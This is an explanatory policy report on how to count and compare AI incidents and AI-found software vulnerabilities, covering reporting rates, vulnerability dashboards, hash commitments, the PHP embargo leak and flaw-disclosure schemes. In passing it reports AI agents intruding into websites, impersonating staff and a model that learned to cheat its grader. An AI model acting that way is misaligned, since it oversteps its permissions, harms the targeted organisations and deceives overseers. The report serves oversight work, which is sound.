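Securities filings are a poor substitute for incident reports. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 incidents with what the companies involved had told American investors. In half the incidents, the company had not disclosed that type of risk before the event and did not disclose it in its next filing. The companies reported fewer than 2 percent of the incidents.

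### Why the totals differ

| Collection | Total | Date | What one entry represents |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database, incidents | Numbered up to 1828 | Mid-November 2026 | An alleged harm or near harm |
| AI Incident Database, reports | 6,173 | May 2026 | One article or other document |
| OECD monitor | About 18,935 | 12 November 2026 | A group of news stories about an incident or a hazard |
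| AIAAIC Repository | 1,009 incidents and 411 issues | September 2024 | An incident or a controversy |
| Allmendinger and colleagues' merged set | 9,001 | Early September 2026 | A distinct event since 2016 in which harm occurred |

The AIAAIC figures come from *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) and are out of date.

The total for the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* is higher than the others partly because it includes hazards, meaning harm that has not happened. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) gives 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards for the OECD monitor, against 1,460 incidents for the AI Incident Database. Hazards therefore made up more than a third of the OECD's entries. Those listed for 9 and 10 November 2026 include a forecast that Germany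 will lose 800,000 jobs over 15 years, Norway's limits on new data centres, and Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese components.

The incident total also depends on how the OECD's software merges articles. The software adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to become separate events. For example, an entry dated 10 November and labelled an incident is about Australia's decision to create an AI regulator after the OpenAI agent's intrusion in June. If the monitor also listed the intrusion when the news broke, its total includes the same event at least twice.

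Allmendinger and colleagues screened the OECD's records for actual harm and merged duplicates across all three collections. Of the 9,001 incidents that remained, 2,872 came from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, and the other 6,129 appeared only in the OECD's monitor. Some duplicates probably remain, because the language model that grouped the records was instructed to keep uncertain matches separate.

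How incidents are collected affects the total, even within one subject. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, assembled 1,331 incidents involving children, of which 1,143 came from the OECD, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database. The OECD supplied about 24 times as many as the AI Incident Database.

All three collections depend heavily on what becomes public. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters between an event and a database entry. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, make a record that survives, and pass it to someone who reports it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fall within its scope. The losses multiply, so if each filter let through 70 percent of the events that reached it, only about 12 percent of all events would enter the database.

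Dramatic events in English-speaking countries pass these filters easily, but slow or diffuse harm usually does not. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) says that entries can take months to appear, which makes the databases a poor source on misbehaving agents. The delay is longer when the agent runs inside a developer's or contractor's own systems, where journalists can't see it. Gemini broke into three companies' websites in May, but a list built from news could not have included the break-ins before September.

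Growth in an incident list is just as hard to interpret. The AI Incident Database added 109 incidents from February to April 2026, according to Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) for those months, 148 from May to July, and about 210 more by mid-November. Incidents may be happening more often, but Atherton (2026), in the next *AI Incident Roundup*, warns against treating the entries as a measure of how often harm occurred. After noticing reports of manipulated election videos in Kosovo, he searched the local press for earlier cases, and at least 15 of the 148 incidents added from May to July concern Kosovo. Only 11 of the 148 fall into his category for agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse, which is the closest to what a reviewer of frontier models needs.

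### From reports to rates

For a single developer over a fixed period, the basic relation is:

reports = true events × chance of detection × chance of being reported

The last term is the chance that the developer reports an event it has detected. To compare developers, a reviewer estimates the true number of events by dividing the number of reports by the chance of detection and the chance of reporting, then divides that estimate by the amount of use. For agents, a natural measure of use is the agent-hour, which is one agent running for one hour.

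Suppose developer A files 20 reports over 10 million agent-hours. It detects 80 percent of events and reports all that it detects, so the estimate is 20 ÷ 0.8 = 25 events, or 2.5 per million agent-hours. Developer B files 5 reports over 1 million agent-hours. It detects 20 percent of events and reports half of those, so its reports cover a tenth of what happened. The estimate is 5 ÷ 0.1 = 50 events, or 50 per million agent-hours.

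| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Reports filed | 20 | 5 |
| Reports per million agent-hours | 2 | 5 |
| Share of events that reach a report | 80% | 10% |
| Estimated true events | 25 | 50 |
| Estimated events per million agent-hours | 2.5 | 50 |

A has four times as many reported incidents as B, but B has 2.5 times as many per hour of use. After the correction for detection and reporting, B's rate is 20 times A's.

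Small counts can vary considerably by chance. If events occur independently at a steady rate, and the detection and reporting figures are exact, the 95 percent interval is about 1.5 to 3.9 events per million hours for A and about 16 to 117 for B. The developers clearly differ, but B's estimated rate of 50 should always be reported with its range. Errors in the detection figure matter more. If B detects 10 percent of events instead of 20, its estimated rate doubles to 100.

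A league table based on report counts would also penalise better monitoring. If B improved its monitoring until it detected 80 percent of events, and nothing else changed, its reports would rise from 5 to 20. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) identifies this bias in the figures that OpenAI and Anthropic already publish on misuse of their products, which can rise when the companies spend more on detection.

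It is hard to estimate the chance that a developer detects an event and the chance that it reports an event it has detected. A developer can't learn its detection rate from the events it detected, because they don't show how many it missed. It has to stage a known number of events, without warning the staff who monitor the agents, and count how many they catch. Even then, the rate applies only to the kinds of event staged. The reporting rate is easier to check, because an inspector can compare the developer's internal list of detected events with the reports it filed.

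How much people use a system is often unknown as well. Mengesha and colleagues had to estimate use to study how often chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in conversations with American users about the subject. They found 8 matching entries in the OECD monitor for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but only 1 individual case from 2024 and 3 from 2025 remained after they removed duplicates and general stories about chatbots. They then combined OpenAI's published figures with survey and traffic data, and estimated that chatbots gave about 2.4 million such responses in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

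Over the same period, the number of conversations on the subject rose from about 4 million to 12 million. The harmful share therefore fell from about 60 to 33 percent, even though the number of harmful conversations rose. This estimate is rough because it assumes that other companies' chatbots behaved like ChatGPT, which had only a 59 percent weight in the model. But nobody could have worked out the scale of the problem, or whether the rate was rising or falling, from the 8 and 77 news entries.

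### Estimating what two lists both missed

When nobody knows the detection rate, two separate lists of the same kind of event can sometimes supply an estimate. Ecologists developed the method, called capture-recapture, to count animals, and epidemiologists use it to count cases of disease. If the first list has n1 events, the second has n2, and m events appear on both, then the total number of events N is roughly:

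N ≈ n1 × n2 / m

Suppose one list has 40 events, another has 30, and 12 appear on both. The first list contains 12 of the second list's 30 events, or 40 percent. If the second list is a fair sample of all events, the first list should contain about 40 percent of those too, so its 40 entries imply a total of about 100. The two lists together contain 58 different events (40 + 30 − 12), so about 42 appear on neither. Because the overlap is so small, the uncertainty is large. A standard approximation gives a 95 percent interval of roughly 65 to 130 for the total.

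The method assumes that an event on one list is no more likely than any other to appear on the second. AI incident lists violate this assumption badly when both depend on the same company disclosures. Suppose that 100 events occurred, the developer disclosed 50, and both lists draw only on those disclosures. One list includes 40 of the 50 and the other includes 30. If they choose independently, the first list will include about 80 percent of the events on the second, so about 24 events will appear on both. The formula then gives 40 × 30 / 24 = 50, which counts only the disclosed events and leaves out the other 50. The lists are as long as before, but the larger overlap has lowered the estimate.

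The MIT tracker is the extreme case because everything on it comes from the AI Incident Database. The formula would return the size of that database, implying that no incident was missing. The OECD monitor and the AI Incident Database are less closely tied, but both rely on news.

The estimate can also be too high. This happens when m is too small, either because a reviewer fails to recognise that two entries describe the same event or because the two lists tend to cover different events, as when one editor searches Kosovo's press and another follows American courts. Comparing two lists cannot account for events that had no chance of appearing on either, such as an intrusion that nobody noticed.

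A better second list would come from victims. For example, Epoch AI, a research organisation, published the report of Incident 1828 in the AI Incident Database. In late October 2026, agents run by Trajectory Labs, a safety-testing firm, had tried to exploit Epoch AI's website and impersonated its staff. A national cyber agency could collect such reports and compare them with developers' own filings. The overlap would still be somewhat too large, because some victims, such as Services Australia, learn of an intrusion only when the developer tells them.

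### What aviation and medical devices show

NASA's confidential aviation reporting scheme receives roughly 100,000 reports a year. NASA warns against using the data to infer how common a problem is, because people choose whether to report. A hundred reports of a problem show only that it happened about a hundred times or more.

Willingness to report also changes with events. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026), which combines accident records from many countries, cites a study of US commercial aviation in which accidents helped predict later voluntary reports. It also cites interviews in which pilots operating in Greece gave fear of blame and career damage as reasons not to report. A jump in AI incident reports after the Hugging Face attack could likewise mean that developers had started looking for incidents.

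Even serious accidents are incompletely documented. Of 269 commercial aviation accidents from 2018 to 2023, only 57 percent had a published final report, according to an International Civil Aviation Organization paper that the same study cites. Press coverage doesn't make up for the missing reports, because news attention per fatal accident rose between 1996 and 2017 while fatal accidents became rarer. Aviation accident rates can still be calculated because airlines record their flights and flying hours. The nearest equivalent in AI is self-driving cars. American developers must report crashes to the road-safety regulator, and some also publish the miles their cars have driven.

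An incident total is hard to interpret without knowing how often the product was used. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for example, receives more than two million reports a year of deaths, injuries and malfunctions that may involve a medical device, and publishes them in a database called MAUDE. The agency says these reports alone cannot establish how often a device fails or which of two devices is safer. Many failures go unreported, and the database does not record how often each device is used, so a device with 500 reports may be dangerous or just very widely used.

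Under-reporting can be extreme. In 1986 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the FDA received reports of less than 1 percent of medical device problems in hospitals. Congress and the FDA have since tightened the rules, so that figure doesn't describe the present system, but any new reporting system could have the same problem.

Some proposals would let AI developers report minor incidents in aggregate. The FDA for years allowed some device manufacturers to do this, filing summaries of malfunctions in a database closed to the public. Kaiser Health News reported in 2019 that the public database received 84 reports about surgical staplers in 2016, while the closed one received nearly 10,000. A surgeon who checked only the public database would have been badly misled. Aggregate reporting can save everyone time, but the public total has to include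 the incidents reported this way.

### What a comparable record contains

Existing AI incident databases do not share a format. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database collect different fields, and neither was built to compare developers. Several proposals would add detail about causes. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points to a draft of the EU code of practice that asked developers for the chain of events and a root-cause analysis. Turri (2026), in *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice*, suggests linking incident reports to registries of AI systems so that investigators can trace a system's history. These additions would help a reviewer understand a single incident, but comparing developers also requires other fields.

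| Field | Why a reviewer needs it |
|---|---|
| A shared identifier, with links to entries elsewhere | To remove duplicates and measure the overlap between lists |
| The definition applied, and whether the event was an incident or a near miss | To avoid comparing one developer's near misses with another's incidents |
| Type: attack on the AI system, misuse by a person, or malfunction | To separate failures with different causes |
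| Number of separate occurrences | Claude's 20 visa applications could count as one incident or as 20 |
| Dates when the event began, when someone detected it and when the developer reported it | To assign the event to the right period and measure delays |
| Developer, model version and operator | To attribute the event |
| Setting: test, internal use or public use, and which safeguards were on | To compare like with like |
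| Who detected it | To see how much the developer's own monitoring finds |
| Harm, chain of events and cause | To judge severity and recognise repeats |
| Agent-hours in the same period and setting | To calculate a rate |
| Share of agent activity monitored, and detection rate in staged tests | To correct for missed events |
| Share of detected events reported, and the rule for leaving others out | To correct for unreported events |

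Current records often lack basic information. Allmendinger and colleagues found when the harm began in 1,036 of their 1,901 incidents and had to use the database's own date for the other 865. Epoch AI did not name a model or developer in its account of the attack on its website, because it had not verified which were involved. That was a responsible choice, but it means nobody can add the attack to a developer's count.

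Agent-hours also vary in risk. An hour spent testing a model's hacking skills with its safeguards off offers far more chances for an incident than an hour spent summarising documents. If a developer reports only a company-wide total, millions of hours of harmless office work could hide a high incident rate in its test environments.

The figures for agent-hours, monitoring and reporting cover a period of time, so a developer would have to file them on a schedule, even if nothing had gone wrong.

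## Vulnerability reports and published vulnerability counts

Developers also publish totals of the security holes their models have found in other people's software. These totals have the same weaknesses as incident totals, along with some of their own, and are easy to confuse with reports of flaws in the models themselves.

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program, such as a web server, that an attacker can exploit. A model that finds many of them is probably good at hacking, so reports of the vulnerabilities it finds help a reviewer judge what it can do. Reports of flaws in the model itself mainly help a reviewer judge its safeguards. Companies advertise the software vulnerabilities their models find, but seldom the flaws that outsiders find in those models.

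### From a suspected flaw to an installed fix

The model reads a program's source code, or runs the program on unusual inputs, and produces a candidate vulnerability, which may be a crash or just a theory about what an attacker could do. Some candidates are wrong, for example because another part of the program blocks the attack. To validate a candidate, someone has to reproduce the problem and decide whether it matters for security.

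The finder then tells the software's maintainers privately and publishes the details only after they have had time to fix the flaw. This is called coordinated disclosure, and the period of silence is an embargo. Ninety days is a common limit, but the parties usually settle the dates themselves. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) warns that the private advisory form on GitHub, where much open-source software is developed, has no field for an embargo or a disclosure date.

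Many flaws also get a CVE number (short for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), which identifies them in a public catalogue. Several hundred organisations, including many software makers, can assign these numbers. They often reserve a number while the details of the flaw are still secret. Some flaws get a GitHub Security Advisory as well or instead, and some maintainers ship a fix without publishing either.

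The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10. The score depends on factors such as whether an attacker can reach the flaw over the internet, whether the attacker needs a password, and how much damage a successful attack would do. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are high, and scores of 9.0 or above are critical. Because the score measures how dangerous a flaw is, not how hard it was to find, it is only a loose guide to the skill of the model that found it.

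Finally, the maintainers release a patch and users have to install it. A published count can come from any of these steps, and the wording often doesn't make clear which one. In May 2026 Anthropic announced that it had "disclosed" 1,596 vulnerabilities. A message on the security site Openwall (2026) pointed out that this meant Anthropic had reported them to maintainers, not that it had made them public.

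### The latest counts

Anthropic (2026) publishes the most detailed figures, on a dashboard that covers open-source software. By 2 November 2026 its models had produced 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities. Six outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009. Anthropic and the firms had reported 5,087 findings to the maintainers of 680 projects, who had acknowledged 3,635 and patched 629.

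Only 1,862 of the 5,087 reports went through the outside firms, so each figure can't be read as a subset of the one before. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 straight to maintainers, sometimes at their request, and warns that these may contain false positives. Nearly two thirds of the reported findings therefore had no outside check before they reached a maintainer, while many of the 6,009 confirmed findings had not yet been reported.

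OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes the company's main public programme, which has the same name, as a combination of its most cyber-capable models and expert human review, run with the security firm Trail of Bits. A running total from Trail of Bits shows 2,055 issues reported across 72 codebases. Maintainers had merged 472 fixes, another 207 fixes were awaiting their approval, and the remaining 1,376 issues were listed as "reported + confirmed". These three figures add up to the total, which Trail of Bits' *Issues found* says includes reports closed during triage, so the 1,376 probably include some rejected reports.

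Google's published figures are smaller and older. In August 2025 it announced that Big Sleep, its bug-finding agent, had reported a first batch of 20 flaws. In October 2025 it said that CodeMender, its agent for repairing flaws, had contributed 72 fixes to open-source projects in six months.

| Programme | Claimed | Validated by outsiders | Reported to maintainers | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, all Claude models, 2 November 2026 | 37,966 candidates | 6,009 of the 6,376 reviewed | 5,087 | 629 |
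| OpenAI and Trail of Bits, Patch the Planet, 2026 | 2,055 issues | No separate figure | 2,055 | 472 |
| Google, Big Sleep, August 2025 | 20 flaws | No figure | 20 | No figure |
| Google, CodeMender, October 2025 | No figure | No figure | No figure | 72 |

The "validated by outsiders" column needs some caution even for Anthropic, because the company engages the six firms and publishes the results. Trail of Bits helps OpenAI find the flaws as well as check them. Maintainers are more independent judges, because a maintainer who writes a patch has usually accepted that something was wrong.

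Outside records offer another check, such as the catalogue run by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer emergency centre. It has 27 differently worded credits containing the name "OpenAI". The most common appears in 26 advisories, and one credits the model itself and specifies its reasoning setting. Several people can share credit for one advisory, so adding up the credits would overstate the number of flaws. Still, the catalogue confirms that OpenAI's people and partners have found real flaws in other organisations' software.

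### Why a larger count may mean little

Anthropic's total combines findings by Claude Mythos Preview, other Mythos-class models and other Claude models, so an official reviewing a new Mythos release can't use it to measure that release. In an earlier update, Anthropic attributed 23,019 candidates to Mythos Preview alone.

The same update shows that a model can overrate the severity of the flaws it finds. Outside firms (and in a few cases Anthropic itself) had assessed 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical. They confirmed 1,587 as real, but only 1,094 as high or critical. About 9 percent of the findings were therefore false positives, and nearly 38 percent, including those false positives, were not high or critical flaws.

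Duplicates can inflate the count at every stage. Three of Anthropic's totals fell from October to November because it had discovered that many reported findings duplicated its other findings, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026). Counts of published identifiers can also be inflated. The dashboard lists two CVE numbers for a single finding in FreeRDP, a remote-desktop program, and a finding can have both a CVE number and a GitHub advisory, so Anthropic's 733 identifiers represent fewer than 733 flaws.

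The outside firms' 94.2 percent confirmation rate also counts flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that maintainers will not fix because they fall outside what the software is meant to withstand. The rate is a reasonable measure of how often the model was right, but a poor measure of how many new, useful discoveries it made.

Search effort may affect vulnerability counts most. A company that spends ten times as much on computing will probably find more flaws with the same model, and one that scans neglected software will find more than one that scans heavily audited software. The ranking of the two large programmes reverses when findings are counted per project, with Anthropic reporting about 7 per project and Patch the Planet about 29 per codebase. That doesn't show that OpenAI's models are better either, since Trail of Bits' engineers may have spent longer on each codebase.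 To compare models, a reviewer would need to know the software searched, the computing budget and the amount of human help, all of which government capability tests can hold constant.

The number of fixes is more reliable than the number of candidates, but it partly reflects the maintainers' workload. Between May and November the patched share of Anthropic's reported findings rose from 6 to 12 percent. The other 88 percent may be false, unimportant or still waiting in a queue. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) reports that maintainers of PHP, the programming language behind most websites, published 15 CVEs between 1 July and 21 October 2026 while working through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. Those reports came from many sources, so they don't measure Anthropic's accuracy, but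 they show how time spent on bad reports can delay patches for good ones.

Some findings have to stay secret. About 4,460 of the findings Anthropic has reported have no patch yet, and publishing them would help attackers. But a developer can also use this as an excuse to hide a weak record. In June, the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that he found "something fishy about the data", and he criticised the company for releasing too few details to check. He also rejected the claim that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws.

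In an early check of the figures, the security company VulnCheck found that Anthropic's public ledger of findings showed only 27 fixed flaws almost three weeks after its launch, although Anthropic had announced 88 advisories. The ledger also lacked the one CVE that Anthropic had named when it announced the project, though Anthropic's November dashboard includes it. In a later check, VulnCheck calculated that only 9.8 percent of findings had reached a maintainer after five months. By November the share was about 13 percent.

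### Checking a large claim with a small sample

A reviewer does not have to reproduce every claimed flaw. Suppose a developer claims 2,000 and the reviewer has the staff to check 200. The reviewer draws 200 at random, tries to reproduce each one, and confirms 170, or 85 percent. The usual 95 percent interval for the true share is:

0.85 ± 1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 / 200) ≈ 0.85 ± 0.05

Applying this result to all 2,000 claims gives an estimate of 1,700 real flaws, with a range of roughly 1,600 to 1,800. The reviewer would have to check about four times as many claims to halve the width of that range.

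The calculation depends on a random draw from a complete list that the developer can no longer edit. If the developer picks the 200, the result describes only those 200. For example, in Anthropic's May update, outsiders had assessed 1,752 of the 6,202 findings that the model rated high or critical, and had confirmed that rating for 62.4 percent of them. Anthropic applied this rate to all 6,202 and projected nearly 3,900 serious flaws. The projection holds only if the assessed findings resembled the other 4,450. It is too high if the outsiders began with the findings that looked most convincing.

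A sample is also bad at revealing duplicates. If the 2,000 claims were really 1,000 flaws, each listed twice, a random sample of 200 would contain both copies of only about 10 flaws. The reviewer would see about 190 different flaws and might conclude that about 5 percent of the list was repetition, when the true figure is half. For each sampled flaw, the reviewer therefore has to search the whole list for other claims with the same cause.

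### Proving that a secret finding exists

A cryptographic hash lets a developer commit to a finding without revealing it. A hash function turns a document of any length into a short string of fixed length. The same document always gives the same string, but changing one comma gives a completely different one. With a good function, nobody can feasibly recover the document from the string or write a second document that produces the same string.

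The developer and the reviewer can use it as follows:

1. The developer writes down the finding, including the affected software, the location of the flaw, its severity and the evidence.
2. The developer hashes the document and publishes the string with a date. Outsiders learn nothing about the flaw.
3. Maintainers fix the flaw while the document stays private.
4. The developer publishes the document. The reviewer hashes it and compares the result with the string published earlier. If they match, the developer has not altered the document since.

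Anthropic's ledger of vulnerability reports records a hash of each document, a string computed from its contents with the standard function SHA-3-512. On 2 November the ledger had 7,349 entries. An entry dated 1 November showed a string beginning 7a7d464d009b and the words "pre-disclosure", with no product name or severity. Anthropic adds the severity once it has told the maintainer, and the product and type of flaw once the disclosure window has closed. Each revealed document includes the original severity ratings, so the company can't raise a rating later without the hash failing to match.

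A matching hash does not show that the flaw was real, and it proves the date only if someone else saw the hash at the time. The ledger's dates come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day it calculated the hash, so a careful reviewer would save a dated copy of the ledger every week. A developer could also commit to thousands of doubtful findings and reveal only the good ones. Anthropic limits this by promising never to remove a hash and by marking entries that it withdraws or finds to be duplicates, so outsiders can at least count those it never reveals. If the document is short and predictable, an attacker can hash likely guesses until one matches. The usual remedy is to add a long random number to the document before hashing it.

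Hashing also makes the sampling check harder to cheat. If the developer first publishes a hash for each of its 2,000 claims, the reviewer can choose 200 strings at random and ask for only those documents. The developer can no longer replace a bad finding with a better one, and the reviewer never has to hold the other 1,800 secrets. (Hash-linked logs use the same functions to protect a sequence of records.)

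A government, too, benefits from holding fewer secrets. A list of thousands of unfixed flaws would be an obvious target for spies. The NSA, which has a leading role in the American review, also breaks into foreign networks, so a developer may reasonably worry about how the agency would use such a list.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

The PHP case shows how little information an attacker might need. About 70 percent of websites use PHP. In 2024, after an outside security audit, a PHP developer noticed the first signs of a serious flaw in how the language handles running out of memory. Nobody knew a practical way to exploit it. The security team couldn't agree on a fix, partly because each option risked breaking other software, and the work stalled and restarted for months.

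In 2026 the PHP Foundation, a non-profit that pays for much of PHP's development, had the code scanned with Claude Mythos and later joined the Patch the Planet programme. On 11 August the security firm Calif, working under that programme, reported that a flaw in PHP could let an attacker take over a server. OpenAI independently reported the same root cause that day, and the security company Wiz reported it on 24 August. The Foundation credits those three reports, not the earlier Mythos scan, with making the danger clear. If each finder had included the flaw in its own total, adding those totals together would have counted it three times.

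The maintainers now had to prepare fixes in secret with a growing number of companies. Barnes (2026) reports in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* that close to 100 vendors were part of the embargo by October. On 16 October, one of the original researchers told Chainguard, which supplies secured software packages, that something was coming in PHP. Chainguard found the same flaw that night with a frontier model and a basic prompt. Moussouris (2026) argues in *PHP2Shell* that giving skilled people a hint amounts to disclosing the flaw.

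On 20 October a user of the forum Hacker News posted the two reserved CVE numbers, the range of affected versions and the kind of attack. Poireault (2026) reported in *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* that the post gave both flaws the maximum severity of 10.0, while the official score was 9.2. The maintainers brought the release forward by a day, to 14:00 UTC on 21 October. They reserved the right in PHP's *News Archive* (2026) to publish even earlier if details leaked or attacks began. Half an hour after they announced the new date, Calif mistakenly posted a video of a demonstration.

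Chainguard then published software containing the fix at 07:41 UTC, more than six hours early. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, argued that other vendors had confirmed attacks and that disclosure rules allow early release in that case. Nils Adermann, a board member of the PHP Foundation, replied that people had only been probing and that nobody had confirmed a working attack. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon had recorded an attempt four days before the patches, but this is consistent with both accounts.

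Barnes sides with the Foundation, arguing that someone is always probing, so probing alone can't justify ending an embargo. That seems right as a general rule. But Lorenc had good reason to doubt that keeping the flaw secret still helped much, because his own team had rediscovered it in an evening. Attackers with a similar model and the same hint could have found it too.

*PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reported that governments and companies took hundreds of websites offline on 21 October. By the end of the month, defenders had largely averted a wave of mass hacks, according to *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026). The embargo therefore provided useful time. It lasted 71 days from Calif's report to the release, and the secret held for most of that period. The earlier silence is harder to defend, because from 2024 until August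 2026 the maintainers had an unresolved problem and little outside pressure to decide on a fix.

A reviewer should therefore avoid collecting even the name of an affected product unless it is necessary. Anthropic rightly withholds that name from its ledger until the disclosure window closes. A government would have learned from a monthly count, a severity range and a hash that something serious was pending, without anyone getting the clue that Chainguard had. Agencies that defend networks are an exception because they need enough detail to prepare warnings.

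### Flaws in the models themselves

The CVE system works best when a flaw belongs to a known version of a product, someone can reproduce it on demand, and a patch removes it. Model flaws often meet none of these conditions. Developers change models and filters on their own servers without giving users a version number for every change. A safeguard may fail on one attempt in fifty, and retraining may make the failure rarer without ending it. The same weakness may also affect several companies' models even though they share no code. CVSS does not help much either, because it measures damage to computer systems and their data and has no obvious score for a model that gives dangerous advice.

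Even testing whether a fix worked requires statistics. Suppose a safeguard failed in 2 percent of attempts, and a tester makes 100 attempts after the fix without a single failure. If the fix had done nothing, the tester would still see that result about 13 percent of the time. The 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate from the same test is about 3 percent, higher than the original rate. It takes about 300 attempts without a failure to bring that limit down to 1 percent.

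Developers decide for themselves which flaws qualify for a CVE number. OpenAI's policy covers technical vulnerabilities in its products but excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and other problems of model behaviour, which are reported through separate channels. The exclusion makes sense given how CVE works, but as a result, a search of the public CVE catalogue for a developer's name will miss most of the flaws that matter for a safety review.

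The best-known proposal for filling this gap is *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, published in March 2025 by Shayne Longpre and colleagues from machine learning, software security and law. It recommends three changes. Outsiders would file standardised flaw reports that identify the system and version, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, and name the policy it violates. Developers would run broad disclosure programmes with a legal safe harbour for researchers. A shared system would send each report to every company the flaw might affect, so that researchers would not have to contact them one by one.

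This safe harbour protects the researcher, unlike the ones proposed for developers that report their own incidents. It is mainly a promise not to sue people who test a model in good faith and follow published rules. Earlier work by some of the same researchers added a promise not to suspend testers' accounts. The second promise matters more for AI than for ordinary software, because a researcher who loses access to a hosted model can't continue testing it, while someone who buys a router can test it at home.

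Developers worry that malicious users would call themselves researchers to escape a ban. Conditions on a safe harbour can reduce this risk, for example by requiring researchers to report flaws promptly and leave other people's data alone. When the danger is serious, a developer could also suspend the account immediately and let an independent panel hear the appeal afterwards. A broad safe harbour would still slow enforcement, so developers have some reason to prefer researchers they choose in advance.

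OpenAI runs a public bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting security flaws in its systems. In 2025, both OpenAI and Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for ways around their models' safeguards against biological weapons. The 2025 programmes accepted only selected participants, and OpenAI required non-disclosure agreements. Bounty programmes give the developer useful evidence, but a government sees it only if the developer passes it on.

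The EU's code of practice goes further. Developers that sign it agree to give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models and not to retaliate against them, legally or technically, for testing or publishing what they find. Evaluators must meet conditions, such as following the developer's disclosure policy. This arrangement is close to the 2025 proposal, except that developers set the criteria for admitting evaluators.

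American protection is narrower. Since 2022, the Justice Department's policy has been not to prosecute good-faith security research under the main anti-hacking law. The policy does not stop a company from suing a researcher or closing their account, and it is unclear how far it covers someone who tests a model for bias or dangerous advice instead of breaking into a system.

AI companies share flaw reports mainly with each other, through the Frontier Model Forum. Both the Forum's exchange and the White House's planned reporting channel rely on what companies choose or agree to send. A reviewer who wants to use outsiders' reports has to ask each developer how many it received, how many it reproduced, how long the fixes took and whether the people who filed the reports were free to publish.

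## What governments know only because developers tell them

A software vulnerability leaves traces outside the company that found it, such as an email to a maintainer or a patch. Much of what a reviewer most needs to know about a model leaves no such trace. Five kinds of information reach a government almost entirely through the developer:

- Results of internal tests. Outsiders can repeat a published test on a released model, but they can't know which tests the developer ran and left out.
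- Unreleased models. A developer may work for months with a model more capable than anything it sells.
- Internal use, including how many agents the company runs, what they may touch and how much of its research they do.
- Training failures, such as a model that learned to cheat its grader until engineers rolled it back. The finished model may show little sign of this.
- The reasons for a release decision: who objected, what evidence they had seen, and which risks the company chose to accept.

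Developers' internal use of AI has become the most pressing of these in Britain. On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, read MPs part of a letter from AISI, which warned that AI companies "are now using AI to build their next models" and called it "highly uncertain" how far this will go (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Testing a finished model can't show how much of its successor it wrote. In October the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed requiring companies to disclose this (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

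### The documents and who reads them

Developers write all the documents in this table.

| Document | Who sees it | What the developer may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| System card | Anyone | Whatever no law requires |
| Safety framework, a standing plan for finding and limiting dangerous abilities | Anyone | Secrets that the law allows it to redact |
| Risk report, an assessment of the danger from a company's current models | Anyone, if the company publishes it | Largely the company's choice |
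| Safety case, a structured argument that a model is safe enough for a particular use | Usually the company's own staff | Everything, unless a regulator demands it |
| California's summary of risks from internal use | A few officials at the Office of Emergency Services | The assessment behind the summary |
| Model report under the EU code of practice | The AI Office; the public may get a summary | Very little from the AI Office |

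Safety cases come from industries such as nuclear power and offshore oil, where a regulator reads them and can refuse permission to operate. In AI, mostly the developer's own staff read them. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025, for example, calls for a safety case review before the company releases a model that has reached one of the framework's danger thresholds, and before some large internal deployments.

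California now requires several of these documents by law. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers that have used, or plan to use, more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework covering ten topics, including how they set danger thresholds, use outside assessors, protect model weights and manage the risk that a model used internally gets around oversight. They must comply with the framework and, if they change it materially, publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

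Developers must also write a transparency report for every new frontier model, which can form part of a system card. Smaller developers have to include only basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The law sets no list of tests and no minimum level of detail, so a summary could be two sentences or two hundred pages long.

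SB 53 requires the report by the time the developer deploys the model, so California's officials may first read it when everyone else does. "Deploy" means making the model available to a third party, so internal use doesn't trigger a report, and neither does giving the model to outsiders mainly for development or evaluation. In March 2025, before the law existed, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public without a model card, explaining that the release was experimental, and published the card about three weeks later. A company could try the same argument to claim SB 53's exception for development or evaluation.

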